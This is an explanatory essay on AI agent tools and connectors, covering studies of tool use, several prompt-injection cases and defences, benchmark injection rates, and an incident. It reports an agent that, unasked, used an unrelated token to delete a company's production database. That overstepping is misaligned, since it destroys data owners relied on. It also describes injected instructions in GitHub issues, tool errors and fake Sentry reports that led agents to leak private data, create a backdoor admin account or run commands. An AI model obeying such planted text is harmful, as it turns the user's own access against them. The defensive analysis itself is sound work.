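A sandbox runs the program. The transcript goes directly from one service to the other, and only what the program prints reaches the model. The model can also browse the available tools as files in a folder and open only the two definitions it needs. Anthropic says this cuts token use from 150,000 to 2,000, and calls that "a time and cost saving of 98.7%". The figure is for an illustrative case, and fewer tokens don't guarantee an equal saving in time.

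Measured savings are smaller. In a later post, Anthropic reports that average token use on complex research tasks fell by 37%, from 43,588 to 27,297. *Code Execution with MCP* (Sezer, 2025) reports that input tokens fell by 78.5% in a small test, while the success rate stayed at 100%. But the average time rose by 7%, and the model wrote more than twice as much output because it had to produce code.

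Code also changes what people and models can check. Anthropic describes a program that copies customers' names and email addresses from a spreadsheet to Salesforce without the model seeing them. This protects privacy, but the model can't notice if a row looks wrong. A single program can also update a thousand records, so a user who approves whole programs approves much more at once than one who approves each call. A host can still inspect the individual calls. On Anthropic's platform, the developer chooses which tools code may use, and the developer's application receives each call separately, labeled as coming from code.

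Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods more systematically in *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution*. They built one agent that called tools step by step and another that wrote programs, and ran each with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. The tasks came from MCP-Bench, a set of tests that use real MCP servers. The researchers chose ten of its 28 servers and gave the agents two tasks for each, plus ten tasks that needed two servers and four that needed three. Three judges based on GPT-4o scored the results.

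The agent that wrote code used fewer tokens and less time on average, and the token savings grew as tasks involved more servers. It finished most tasks with a single program, while the step-by-step agent often needed dozens of turns. A few of the code-writing agent's runs were unusually slow, mainly because it spent a long time searching for tools.

Quality was similar for most tasks, but the agent that wrote code did worse on some of the three-server tasks. It had to plan the whole job in advance, and if it left out a condition, the program carried on without it. The step-by-step agent could notice an unexpected result and change course. Felendler and colleagues recommend code for calculations and jobs with many independent calls, and step-by-step calls for open-ended reading, such as deciding which Reddit posts are relevant.

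This is reasonable advice, but the evidence about work across several services is limited. Only four tasks used three servers, and all three models are much older than those in Willison's session. Newer models may plan better or check their programs' results more carefully.

The same study lists 16 kinds of attack on agents that write code, and demonstrates four with a database server that the researchers controlled. In one, the user asked only for a list of people with access to a door. A tool returned the correct database structure and then raised an error. The error message contained an instruction to create an administrator account called admin_backdoor and give it full access. These agents use error messages to fix their programs, so the instruction became part of the text from which the model wrote its next attempt, and the attack succeeded in escalating privileges.

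In another attack, a tool description required a step that always broke the database connection, and the agent kept rewriting its program without ever running the query. Felendler and colleagues argue that step-by-step calls would give a person more chances to intervene between failures, though that depends on someone watching. In a third attack, the server returned the wrong person's passkey, and the agent used it to look up the wrong person's doors. This attack seems much less specific to code, because a server that returns false data could mislead either kind of agent.

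### The tools that went unused

Tools can be available without being used, and Willison is far from a typical user. He writes MCP servers, pays for a plan that includes Work, and had collected his 171 folders within eight weeks of the product's launch. His session shows how much one person can connect to a commercially available agent, but not what most agents have or do, which would require data from many users and tools.

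The jobs Willison has described publicly use a small part of the 232 tools. He had Work find the places in London with a medieval image of a pelican and publish a site about them. It also assembled map boundaries from government data, generated running routes, and checked a public code repository every hour until a new version of Python appeared. Web access, a shell, Sites and scheduled prompts could do most of this. Even the Python job didn't need the GitHub connector, because Willison told Work to copy the repository with git and update the copy each hour. He may well use the mail and calendar tools for private tasks he doesn't write about.

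## A count of 177,436 public agent tools

Stein's March 2026 study is the best source for a view across many developers. It covers 177,436 tools on public MCP servers, created between November 2024 and February 2026. Stein describes this as the largest dataset of agent tools so far.

A tool can be in the dataset even if no agent has ever called it. A *published* tool is one whose code is online, an *installed* tool belongs to a server that somebody has fetched onto a machine, and a *used* tool is one that a model has called. *MCP-Eco* (2026) also records 9,200 declarations, in which a repository's configuration names a server for the host to start, whether or not anyone then starts it. Stein counts published tools directly and estimates installation from downloads. Stein's study has no records of calls, although its abstract describes the download figures as "usage".

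### How Stein built the dataset

Stein searched GitHub for repositories with at least one star that mentioned "mcp server" in their name, description, tags or readme. Stein then added servers from Smithery, an online registry, and checked the coverage against two popular lists. This produced 73,338 candidates. Stein removed duplicates and anything without a star, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 check that each remaining entry was a real server, and kept only those that clearly defined their tools. That left 19,388 servers, with an average of about nine tools each.

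Stein took the tools from readmes and did not run the servers. The dataset therefore omits undocumented tools and may include some that never worked. It also omits private servers. Stein treats the results as a lower bound on the actions available to agents.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 then labelled each tool as perception, reasoning or action, using its name, description and parameters. It judged separately whether each server was narrow-purpose or general-purpose, and every tool inherited its server's label. For example, the Desktop Commander server can run any shell command, so its file-reading tool also counts as general-purpose.

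Stein sorted the tools by type of work using O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database with 18,796 work tasks. The full list doesn't fit in a model's context window, so the model first chose one of 12 broad domains, then a narrower cluster, then a task. Stein uses the broad domains because the finer assignments are less reliable.

Fourteen people with master's degrees or doctorates in machine learning labeled samples of 100 tools or 100 servers without seeing the model's answers. They agreed with the model on 81% of the perception, reasoning and action labels, 78% of the servers' broad domains and 72% of the generality labels. When one category is very common, raters will often agree just by picking it, which can make these percentages misleading. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this. It is 0 when raters agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.7 for perception,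 reasoning and action, but only 0.32 for the servers' domains and 0.3 for generality. The action labels are therefore fairly reliable, but the findings about general-purpose tools depend on a distinction that even experts struggle to apply consistently.

### What developers publish and what people download

Stein found download counts on NPM and PyPI, the main public collections of JavaScript and Python packages, for 3,854 of the servers, which contain 42,498 tools. The other four-fifths of the servers have no download data. The table shows a breakdown of all published tools by category, alongside the same breakdown weighted by downloads over the whole period.

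| Category | Share of published tools | Share weighted by downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action | 36.0% | 64.8% |
| General-purpose | 14.3% | 45.4% |
| Computer and mathematical work | 65.8% | 92.0% |

Half of the tools that developers publish only read information, but most downloads are of servers with action tools, which change things. Early downloads were mostly of perception and reasoning tools, but action tools rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, and from 21% to 71% among servers published by registered companies. Tools for particular software packages drove the first part of the rise, and tools that control a browser or a whole computer drove more of it later. The 27% starting figure is based on very few downloads, since the monthly total was still only about 80,000 in January 2025, compared with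 14 million in February 2026.

General-purpose tools rose from 41% to 50% of downloads, while the general-purpose share of published servers stayed near 21%. The shift therefore came from what people chose to install rather than what developers published. Ninety-four percent of general-purpose server downloads involved action.

Software development and other IT work accounts for 67% of published tools and 90% of server downloads. Business management, finance and customer service come next, with 18% of tools but only 5% of server downloads.

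Stein also estimated how consequential the work is, using an O\*NET survey in which employees rate how much their decisions affect other people or their employer. Most action tools support medium-stakes occupations, such as systems administration. In high-stakes occupations, the tools usually support less consequential tasks. For example, a medical tool may process images but not authorise prescriptions. This measure is weak for coding agents because it rates occupations rather than individual tools. A tool that can delete a company's live database would probably count as medium-stakes, because systems administrators use it.

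Finance is the main exception, with more action tools for high-stakes occupations than expected from the overall pattern. Stein reports that the number of servers able to make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. This is a 34-fold increase, but the number of public tools grew 36-fold over the same months, so payment servers seem to have grown roughly in line with everything else. Stein also describes the category inconsistently, in the text as servers that can execute payments and in a caption as servers with "any tools for payments", which might include some that only display an invoice.

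The share of new servers that showed signs of AI assistance in their first month rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. Stein looked for labels that coding agents leave in a repository, such as a co-author line or a configuration file for Claude Code, and counted a server as AI-assisted if it had at least one. The method misses code that a programmer copied from a chat window. Part of the rise may therefore come from programmers who already used AI and switched to agents that label their work.

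Stein compared this method with Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text, on the readmes of 197 repositories, and the two agreed on 53% of them. Two unrelated tests that reported AI involvement as often as these did would also agree on about 53%, so the comparison doesn't support the method. It doesn't refute the method either, because Pangram judges documentation and Stein's labels concern code. Even if the 62% is right, it doesn't show agents widening their own access, because a person may have asked for the server and decided to publish it.

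The paper's geographic figures are less consistent. It puts the United States at about 50% of downloads in one passage and 57% in another, and China at 5% or 11%. The figures for China may differ because one passage describes only servers with action tools and the other describes all types. The data cover only PyPI downloads, located by IP address, so a download to a cloud machine in Virginia probably counts as American even if the developer renting the machine is in Brazil.

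### From a download to a tool call

A download applies to a whole server, so Stein counts each install as one use of every tool on that server. Suppose 1,000 people install a server with two tools that read and eight that write. Stein's method gives 10,000 tool uses, of which 8,000, or 80%, are actions, even if all 1,000 people only ever read.

Most servers mix tools of different kinds, so this affects much of the dataset. It also gives more weight to servers with many tools, since one install of a server with thirty tools counts as thirty uses.

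A constant distortion would affect the trend less than the level, but the trend may be distorted too, because Stein's classification treats search as perception and browser automation as action. If a developer replaces a search server with a browser server but still uses it to read documentation, this counts as a move from perception to action. The agent can now click and fill in forms, which extends its reach, but it may be doing the same work as before.

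Stein also recorded each server's tools only once, in October 2025 or, for newer servers, in February 2026. If a server added eight writing tools in mid-2025, those tools are therefore counted in its 2024 downloads too. Because the method leaves out changes to a server's tools over time, the rise from 27% to 65% must reflect changes in which servers people downloaded. If many servers gained writing tools over time, the true rise in available actions was larger.

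Downloads are concentrated in a few servers. On NPM, 13 servers account for 79.3% of downloads, and on PyPI another 13 account for 42.9%. Stein acknowledges that mislabelling a few popular servers could affect the findings. The human checks used random samples, so they provide little evidence about those servers. We would probably learn more about the download shares by checking the 26 by hand than by checking another random sample of 100.

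Download counts also miss cached copies, private mirrors and remote servers, which need no download. Adding a server to a coding agent on a fresh virtual machine counts as a download, but adding a ready-made connector in Claude's web app does not. Stein concludes that the data may mostly reflect what developers are trying out rather than what runs in routine production. Smithery's use counts, which include remote servers, support this concern. In the paper's text, IT tools make up about 80% of uses there, compared with 90% of downloads, while the appendix gives 65% and 75%.

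Later papers have dropped many of these cautions. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, repeat the rise from 27% to 65% as a share of usage. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) calls the rise a shift to "high-stakes action tools", which contradicts Stein's own finding about medium-stakes occupations.

There is better evidence that installation is common. Canale and Soulis cite a vendor's survey of nearly 10,000 developer environments, in which 50.8% of developers had at least one MCP server installed. But an installed and working server may still go unused. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) describes 21 runs of a software task in which the GitHub MCP server was confirmed as connected. The agent used only MCP tools in six runs, only the shell in six, both in six, and no tools at all in three. Telling the agent which interface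 to use made little difference.

This was a small experiment on one kind of task, and GitHub tasks favour the shell because models already know GitHub's gh program. Still, the agent never called the server in nine of the 21 runs, although a count based on installations would have included a use of every tool on it.

### Studies of actual calls and sessions

Companies that run models, and researchers with access to session logs, can observe use directly. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* appeared a month before Stein's study. It includes a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API. Software engineering made up nearly 50% of them, while business intelligence, customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each made up no more than a few percent.

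The sample includes some consequential work, such as retrieving patients' medical records, deploying fixes to live web applications and trading cryptocurrency. Anthropic can't tell which of these actions were real rather than simulations or tests. It estimated that 73% of calls had a human involved in some way, but considers this an upper bound because its classifier sometimes flagged human involvement where there was none.

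The sample counts calls, so it overrepresents jobs that take many steps, as software work often does. The software share of all agent deployments could therefore be lower than 50%. Anthropic also cannot reliably link API calls into sessions. Its data can show one call reading a customer record and another sending an email, but not whether both calls belonged to the same session.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected logs of almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions from more than 700 public repositories whose developers had agreed to record them. The agents made 1,996,558 tool calls. More than 45% were shell commands, mostly for working with files and git, the program that tracks changes to code. Reading and editing files made up much of the rest. MCP tools that users had installed accounted for 27,327 calls, or 1.4%.

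This is probably the clearest evidence of how little coding agents relied on connectors in ordinary programming. It also shows a large gap in Stein's dataset, which covers tools on MCP servers and so misses the shell built into a coding agent. Some shell calls also reached outside services, so the 1.4% is not the share of calls that left the repository. The commands Baumann and colleagues list include gcloud and gh, the command-line tools for Google Cloud and GitHub.

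The sample is also limited to early adopters working on public code. About 69% of the data comes from Claude Code, and about 16% of the sessions come from the repository of the company that makes the recording tool. The sample includes few employees whose companies connect agents to sales records and internal wikis. A tool's share of calls is also a poor guide to its consequences. An agent may run a hundred shell commands to look around a project and make one MCP call that changes a customer's account.

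Work in Claude Code has become more varied. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 interactive sessions from roughly 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model assigned each session to the single activity that best described it. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. The share spent operating software, which includes deployment, configuration and monitoring, rose from 14% to 21%. The combined share for writing documents and analysing data rose from about 10% to 20%.

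Over the whole period, 56% of sessions were still mainly for writing, fixing or testing code, or for directing other agents and automated pipelines. The rise in operating software may matter most for reach, because deploying or configuring a program often changes something outside the repository. But the categories describe a session's purpose, not which systems it touched or whether it used a connector. A session that fixes a bug and then deploys the fix gets only one label. The user base was also growing quickly, so some of the change may come from new kinds of users rather than existing users giving their agents a wider range of work.

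*The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) reports a similar pattern for OpenAI's Codex, whose users now also edit documents, analyse spreadsheets and draft memos. Within OpenAI, Codex's share of the text that employees generate with the company's products is rising in every job function, fastest in technical ones. Outside the company, use remains more concentrated among developers. OpenAI's employees are not typical users, since their company makes the product, but their use shows that the same agent can be useful in many kinds of job.

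### Wider reach and mostly software work

These figures could mean that agents are gaining much wider access, since people increasingly install tools that change things and half of the downloads are now for general-purpose ones. They could also mean that coding agents are still used mainly for coding, since nearly all the downloads are for IT tools and software is still the largest category in most direct measurements. Both can be true, because what agents can reach differs from what people use them for. Downloads are weak evidence of reach, while session studies show what people ask agents to do with that access.

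A developer may, for example, install Microsoft's Playwright browser server only to test the login page of a web shop. This is software work, and Stein's method would count the install under IT. But the same server can also open a supplier's website, and if its browser is signed in to webmail, it can probably read and send messages. Even if the developer never asks the agent to do this, an injected instruction could make it do so.

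The browser example also suggests that the 90% figure overstates software work. Stein assigns each tool one typical use, and one of the clusters in the IT domain consists of search tools, which people in any occupation might want. Stein acknowledges that the method can't meaningfully classify what agents do with general-purpose tools. If an accountant installs a browser server to collect invoices, this may still count as IT work in the data.

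Studies of other products suggest that a product's audience strongly affects the kinds of work it is used for. In Stein's comparison table, computer and mathematical work accounts for 58% of the text processed through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. For Comet, a browser agent that Perplexity sells to the general public, it was 30.4% of queries. Comet's main tool is a browser, one of the most general kinds in Stein's dataset, and people mostly use it for other work. Coding agents may therefore be concentrated on software largely because of who uses them, and that concentration could decline as products like ChatGPT Work reach more people.

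For now, the direct studies only moderately support the idea of a general-purpose operator. They show agents doing more kinds of work, but they don't show a single session changing many unrelated systems. To measure that, researchers would need to count the services each session reads and changes, in companies as well as public repositories.

Stein expects counts of tools to become less informative as general-purpose tools spread, since a browser tool's description reveals little about the work an agent uses it for. The study suggests tracking published skills as well. A skill for preparing tax returns would at least identify the work, even if the agent did all of it in a browser. Stein also warns that monitoring public tools would stop being useful if agents began building their own tools as needed.

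## The GitHub connector and the issue that exposed private repositories

Stein's census counts tools one at a time, so it can't show what the tools in a single session make possible together. The best-known example involved only one connector, GitHub's official MCP server. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited*, by Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner (26 May 2025), describes how a stranger could get a developer's agent to publish information from the developer's private repositories. Invariant Labs, a Zurich company, sells security software for agents.

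### The demonstration

On GitHub, an *issue* is a bug report or request posted to a repository, and a *pull request* is a proposed change to the code. If the repository is public, any GitHub user can open an issue and anyone can read a pull request.

Milanta and Beurer-Kellner used a GitHub account whose one public repository held a simple Pacman game. The account also had several private repositories with personal projects and details about its owner. They connected it through GitHub's MCP server to Claude Desktop, Anthropic's chat application, running Claude 4 Opus, which was very new at the time.

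Playing the attacker, they opened an issue on the Pacman repository that contained instructions for an agent. They then acted as the owner and asked Claude to look at the repository's open issues. Claude went through the list until it reached the planted issue and followed the instructions. It read the private repositories and opened a pull request on the Pacman repository with what it had found, including the names of private repositories and the owner's salary and plan to move to South America.

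Invariant Labs demonstrated the attack on repositories made for the purpose and does not report any real theft. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* confirms that the proof of concept used no bug in the server. The tools' descriptions were accurate, and the owner's access allowed every call Claude made. Invariant Labs therefore concludes that GitHub can't solve the problem by patching the server.

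The session never gained more access than it had at the start. The agent acted on a stranger's text with all of the owner's rights, which is an example of the confused deputy problem. The owner's task was small, but nothing limited the agent's permissions to what it required.

### Three capabilities and 120 combinations

Simon Willison had already warned about MCP and prompt injection. In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, his comment on the demonstration, he says his big concern had been people combining several servers: one with private data, one that reads malicious text and perhaps one that can send data out. But GitHub's server alone can read strangers' issues, read the user's private repositories and open pull requests that strangers can read.

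These are the three parts of the lethal trifecta, and the last is broad. Willison (2025) points out in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that any tool that can make a web request can carry stolen data, even if it only loads an image. A link that the user clicks can do the same.

Willison also lists more than a dozen earlier attacks of this kind, on products including ChatGPT, Slack and Google's NotebookLM. The vendors fixed almost all of the flaws promptly, usually by blocking the route through which data left. A vendor can do that in its own product, but no vendor controls the whole set of tools when a user combines them from different vendors.

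The number of dangerous combinations grows quickly as a user adds connectors. Suppose a session has four connectors that bring in outside text, six that hold private data and five that can send data out. An attack needs one of each, so there are 4 × 6 × 5 = 120 combinations. Adding one connector that does all three, as GitHub's server does, raises the number to 5 × 7 × 6 = 210.

Of the 90 new combinations, 74 use the new connector for one of the three jobs, 15 use it for two, and one uses it for all three, which is the Pacman case. Adding a connector that only holds private data would have created just 20 new combinations.

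Removing a whole class of connectors helps much more than removing a single connector. Disconnecting one of the original four sources of outside text still leaves 90 of the 120 combinations, and an attacker needs only one that works. Disconnecting all four leaves none, as does disconnecting all six connectors with private data or all five that can send.

These counts treat all combinations as equal, but a connector that can only message colleagues is a poor way to get stolen data out. The counts also leave out the agent's built-in tools. This omission matters a great deal for coding agents because a shell with network access can fetch a stranger's text and send data anywhere, so disconnecting all five sending connectors would not bring the true number to zero.

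### Flaws in the Git server

Anthropic maintains an official MCP server for Git, which works with repositories on the user's disk. The security startup Cyata describes three flaws in it in *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server*. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic’s official Git MCP server hit by chained flaws* (2026) reported the findings on 20 January 2026, the day Cyata released them.

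A user could configure the server for one repository, but the code never checked the folder named in each call against this setting. Because the model writes the calls, an injected instruction could lead it to name other folders and bring private files into the context window, or delete files. The protocol's maintainers suggest configured folders as a replacement for Roots. This server, a reference implementation for other developers, shows how such a setting can fail.

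To run an attacker's code, an agent also had to be able to write ordinary files. The Filesystem server and the built-in editing tools of several programming environments allowed this. Git runs certain commands it finds in its settings files, so an agent that could write those files with one tool and start Git with another could run a program of the attacker's choice.

TechRadar's *Anthropic's official Git MCP server had some worrying security flaws* quotes Cyata as saying that each server might look safe in isolation but the two make "a toxic combination". Cyata's findings support this only for running code, since reading and deleting files required just the Git server.

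Unlike the GitHub issue, these were ordinary bugs that a patch could fix. Cyata reported them in June 2025. Anthropic filed the report as informative, accepted it in September after Cyata showed more serious effects, and released a fix in December. TechRadar found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaws. The trifecta also describes this case less well, because an agent that deletes files or runs hostile code does damage even if no data leaves the machine.

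### Fake errors in Sentry

The third case involves Sentry, an error-monitoring service. *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) describes research by Tenet Security, which also sells protection for agents. Applications send error reports to Sentry using a key visible in websites' code, so outsiders can send reports too. Tenet sent fake errors containing a command formatted to look like Sentry's own repair advice. When a developer asked an agent to fix the unresolved errors, the agent fetched the report through Sentry's MCP server and ran the command with the developer's permissions.

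The Sentry connector supplied only the outside text, and the agent's shell and the credentials on the developer's machine supplied the rest. Someone sorting connectors into the three classes could easily have put Sentry under private data alone, because its records describe failures in the company's own software.

Tenet claims an 85% success rate across popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* attributes the figure to controlled tests, while Muncaster reports it alongside a count of more than 100 real targets. According to SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports*, Tenet got its test code to run through coding assistants at over 100 companies, one of them a Fortune 100 technology firm. If that is correct, it is stronger evidence of practical risk than a demonstration on the researchers' own account.

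Tenet's other headline number, 2,388 exposed organisations, is weaker evidence because it counts organisations with a usable public key, whether or not their developers have connected an agent to Sentry.

Sentry acknowledged the problem but called it "technically not defensible". Its only change was a filter for a single string, according to The Next Web. The agents also ran the code even when instructed to ignore untrusted data.

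### Removing the private data

Invariant Labs mainly recommends limiting each session to one repository. Its sample policy compares the repository in each GitHub call with the one in earlier calls, and blocks the call if they differ. This would have stopped the demonstration, because Claude had to read the Pacman issues before it went to the private repositories.

Invariant Labs sells Guardrails, the product that enforces the policy. Willison is deeply suspicious of guardrail products because catching 95% of attacks is a failing grade in web security. But he objects to products that try to recognise attacks, so his objection seems much weaker against a rule that compares two repository names.

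A developer who needs to change an application and the library it depends on would also have to use two sessions or suspend the rule. The sample policy checks only calls to GitHub's tools, so an agent with a shell might copy a second repository with git, and a mail connector would still give it access to private data. A token limited to one repository also restricts the shell, provided the machine has no broader credential.

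GitHub has not made this the default. In January 2026, GitHub (2026) began to filter the server's tool list by the permissions of the user's token, so the model doesn't see tools that would fail. This saves space in the context window but doesn't change the token's permissions. In its June description of the server, GitHub (2026) still advertises work across any repository the user can access.

### Removing the outside text

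DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* describes a May 2025 proposal for the server to show an agent only text written by people with push access, the right to change a repository's code. DevClass called the idea interesting but crude, because it would hide many useful contributions.

GitHub (2025) added an optional setting called lockdown mode in December 2025. With it on, the server returns an error instead of the text of a public repository's issue if the issue's author lacks push access. In other issues, it removes comments from people without push access. The setting does not affect private repositories.

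Lockdown mode would have kept the planted issue away from Claude. It would also have prevented much of what the owner asked for, since public projects keep issue lists largely to hear from strangers. GitHub's documentation for automated workflows lists spam detection and sorting new issues among the jobs that may need lockdown off, with other safety controls in place.

Lockdown mode can also block more than users expect. In Classmethod's *Reducing Prompt Injection Risk with GitHub MCP Lockdown Mode* (2026), a developer turned it on and requested an issue whose author should have had push access, but the server refused. The developer was not a collaborator on that repository, and his token apparently could not look up the author's permissions. He concluded that lockdown suits people protecting their own repositories but not people reading other projects.

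The December release also added a filter, on by default, that removes invisible characters and other text a human reader would not see. It is a sensible precaution against hidden instructions, but it would not have removed the instructions in the Pacman issue, which were visible.

### Closing the way out

In August 2025, GitHub (2025) made its remote server scan tool calls that involve public repositories and block any that contain a secret, such as a password or key. Users can override a block. According to GitHub's current documentation, the scan is still on by default for public repositories. GitHub warned at launch that the scan does not stop leaks of other data. A salary and a plan to emigrate are not secrets in this sense, so the scan would not have stopped the Pacman pull request.

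The server also has a read-only mode, which would have stopped this leak because an agent without write tools can't open a pull request. In that mode, the developer has to publish any fix by other means. Another connector, a browser or a shell in the same session could still send the data out.

Read-only access would not have helped against Tenet's attack, since the agent only had to read from Sentry. In Cyata's case, one of the tools that could destroy files was meant for comparing versions of code, which most people would expect to be harmless.

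Asking a person before each write is more flexible. Claude Desktop asked before each call by default, so an attentive owner could have seen the private details in the proposed pull request and refused it. Invariant Labs argues that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. DevClass makes a similar point about confirmation fatigue, arguing that approval protects users only if they read the details, which is burdensome when an agent makes many calls.

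Coding agents have since moved further from asking users for approval. Claude Code's auto mode, which uses a classifier to review actions, became the default on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans in 2026, according to Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*.

### How often injections succeed

Better-trained models may make these safeguards unnecessary. Claude 4 Opus followed Invariant Labs' injection, which the company called relatively simple, but current models would probably resist that text, and the measured success rates of injections have fallen a long way.

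The largest public test is a competition run by Gray Swan, a security company. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) reports that 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios covering tool calls, coding and computer use. About 3% of the attempts succeeded. Some attempts succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

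Gray Swan and its partners then built a benchmark with 28 new scenarios. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) gives results for 1,130 attacks selected because they worked against several models. The table shows how often an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts.

| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
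| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, at least one of 15 against Sol would succeed about 38% of the time, but the measured figure is 20%. Sol's failures are therefore probably concentrated in certain scenarios, and repeated attempts in the others achieve little.

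Anthropic ran these tests on its competitors' models as well as its own. It tested the Claude models without extra safeguards, while the other companies' public services may have included some. Any such difference should have favoured the competitors, but independent tests would be more convincing.

An attacker has a good chance of succeeding even if agents rarely follow malicious instructions, because planting text takes little effort. If 10,000 agents read the same malicious issue, about 20 will follow it at a rate of 0.2%, and about 310 at 3.1%.

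Anthropic also warns that fixed sets of attacks can create a false sense of security. On the Gray Swan benchmark, single attempts against its previous model, Opus 4.8, succeeded 0.5% of the time. VentureBeat reports that an adaptive attacker, which adjusts its text to the model, succeeded in 7.03% of single attempts in a coding environment, or 2.09% with safeguards on. The scenarios differ, so the rates aren't strictly comparable, but the difference between 0.5% and 7.03% is large enough to take seriously.

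TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) cites a failure rate of about 0.05% for Sol against attacks that arrive directly through chat. OpenAI found higher rates for attacks that arrive through tools and outside content, as they do with connectors.

The most encouraging result is for browsers, where attackers failed against Opus 5 in all 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. That is a large improvement, but even if the scenarios were a random sample of what agents meet on the web, zero successes in 129 would be compatible with a true attack success rate of about 2%. OpenAI and David C have both said that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

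Tenet's 85% looks inconsistent with all of these rates. Tenet has a commercial interest in a high number, and it ran its tests before Opus 5 came out. But the attacks themselves may also differ. An order to publish someone's salary has nothing to do with fixing a bug, so a well-trained model can recognize it as suspicious. In Tenet's test, the user had asked the model to fix errors, and the malicious command looked like the recommended fix. Models are supposed to follow documentation when they repair software, so training them to refuse such commands would probably make them worse at repairs.

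### Meta's Rule of Two

A designer who can't rely on the model can limit what a session combines. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published on 31 October 2025, turns Willison's warning into a rule for doing this. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
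- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three without a fresh context window, the agent should not work autonomously. It needs a person's approval or another reliable check on its actions.

Property C is wider than Willison's third capability because it includes changing things as well as sending data. The rule therefore covers Cyata's file-deletion case, which the trifecta doesn't. Each remedy for the GitHub case removes one of the rule's properties. Lockdown mode removes A, limiting the session to the public repository removes B, and read-only mode removes C as long as no other tool can write or send.

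One of Meta's examples is a coding agent that works across a company's internal infrastructure with few human interruptions. It can access and change some production systems, so it has B and C. To exclude A, Meta would filter everything the agent reads by author, which amounts to applying lockdown mode to every source. Tenet's attack shows how hard this would be, because the filter would have to treat the company's own error reports as if strangers had written them.

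Meta allows an agent to switch capabilities during a session. It might start by browsing the web without access to private data, then gain access to internal systems after the harness has disabled communication. Any malicious text from the web is still in the context window, but the agent can no longer send out what it reads. The switch has to be one-way, because an agent that regained its ability to communicate could have malicious text in its context, access to private data, and a way to send that data out.

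Planted text can also reach a new session through the files that ChatGPT Work sessions share. Meta's rule would be safer if it treated a file as untrustworthy whenever the session that saved it had read outside text.

Meta doesn't claim that the rule is sufficient. An agent that follows it can still make mistakes, and a user may approve a harmful action without reading it. The rule also conflicts with many of the uses that make connectors attractive. An agent that reads incoming mail, looks up customers' records and sends replies has all three properties, so the rule requires somebody to supervise it. Meta admits that the rule suits some sought-after uses badly, such as background work in which human approval is disruptive or ineffective. It hopes that other agents might eventually supervise such work, but for now it prefers conventional software limits and human approval.

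## Production systems reached through stored credentials, the command line and the browser

The attacks on the GitHub, Git and Sentry connectors all relied on an attacker planting malicious text. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted a company's live database with no attacker involved and without going through MCP.

The company, PocketOS, makes software that rental businesses, mostly car rental firms, use for reservations, payments and customer records. It kept its database with Railway, a cloud hosting company. Jer Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* gives the founder's account, and Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives Railway's. Both sides had a reputation to protect, but their accounts agree on the main events.

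### The deletion at PocketOS

On Friday 24 April, an agent in the code editor Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's *staging* environment, a copy of the system for testing changes before they reach *production*, the live system. It ran into a credential mismatch and, though nobody had asked it to delete anything, tried to fix the problem by deleting a Railway *volume*, the cloud disk that holds a database's files. It looked for an API token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses for the company's services.

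The agent then used curl, a standard program for sending web requests, to run a command of this form:

```bash
curl -X POST [Railway's API address] \
  -H "Authorization: Bearer [token]" \
  -d '{"query": "mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: \"...\") }"}'
```

The request identified the volume only by its ID, which did not show whether it belonged to staging or production. The volume belonged to production, and Railway's API deleted it immediately, apparently along with its backups. Crane says this took nine seconds.

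The next morning, people arrived to collect rental cars and the rental firms had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the database. Abdelwahab says PocketOS has all its data back, and Financial Express' *‘AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing’* reports that Crane confirmed the recovery.

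Crane blames both Cursor and Railway. He was using what he considered the best model on the market, with explicit safety rules in the project's configuration, and Cursor advertised guardrails against destructive commands. He concludes that instructions to a model are only advisory and that the API and token system must enforce the limits. Neither account includes a response from Cursor about this accident.

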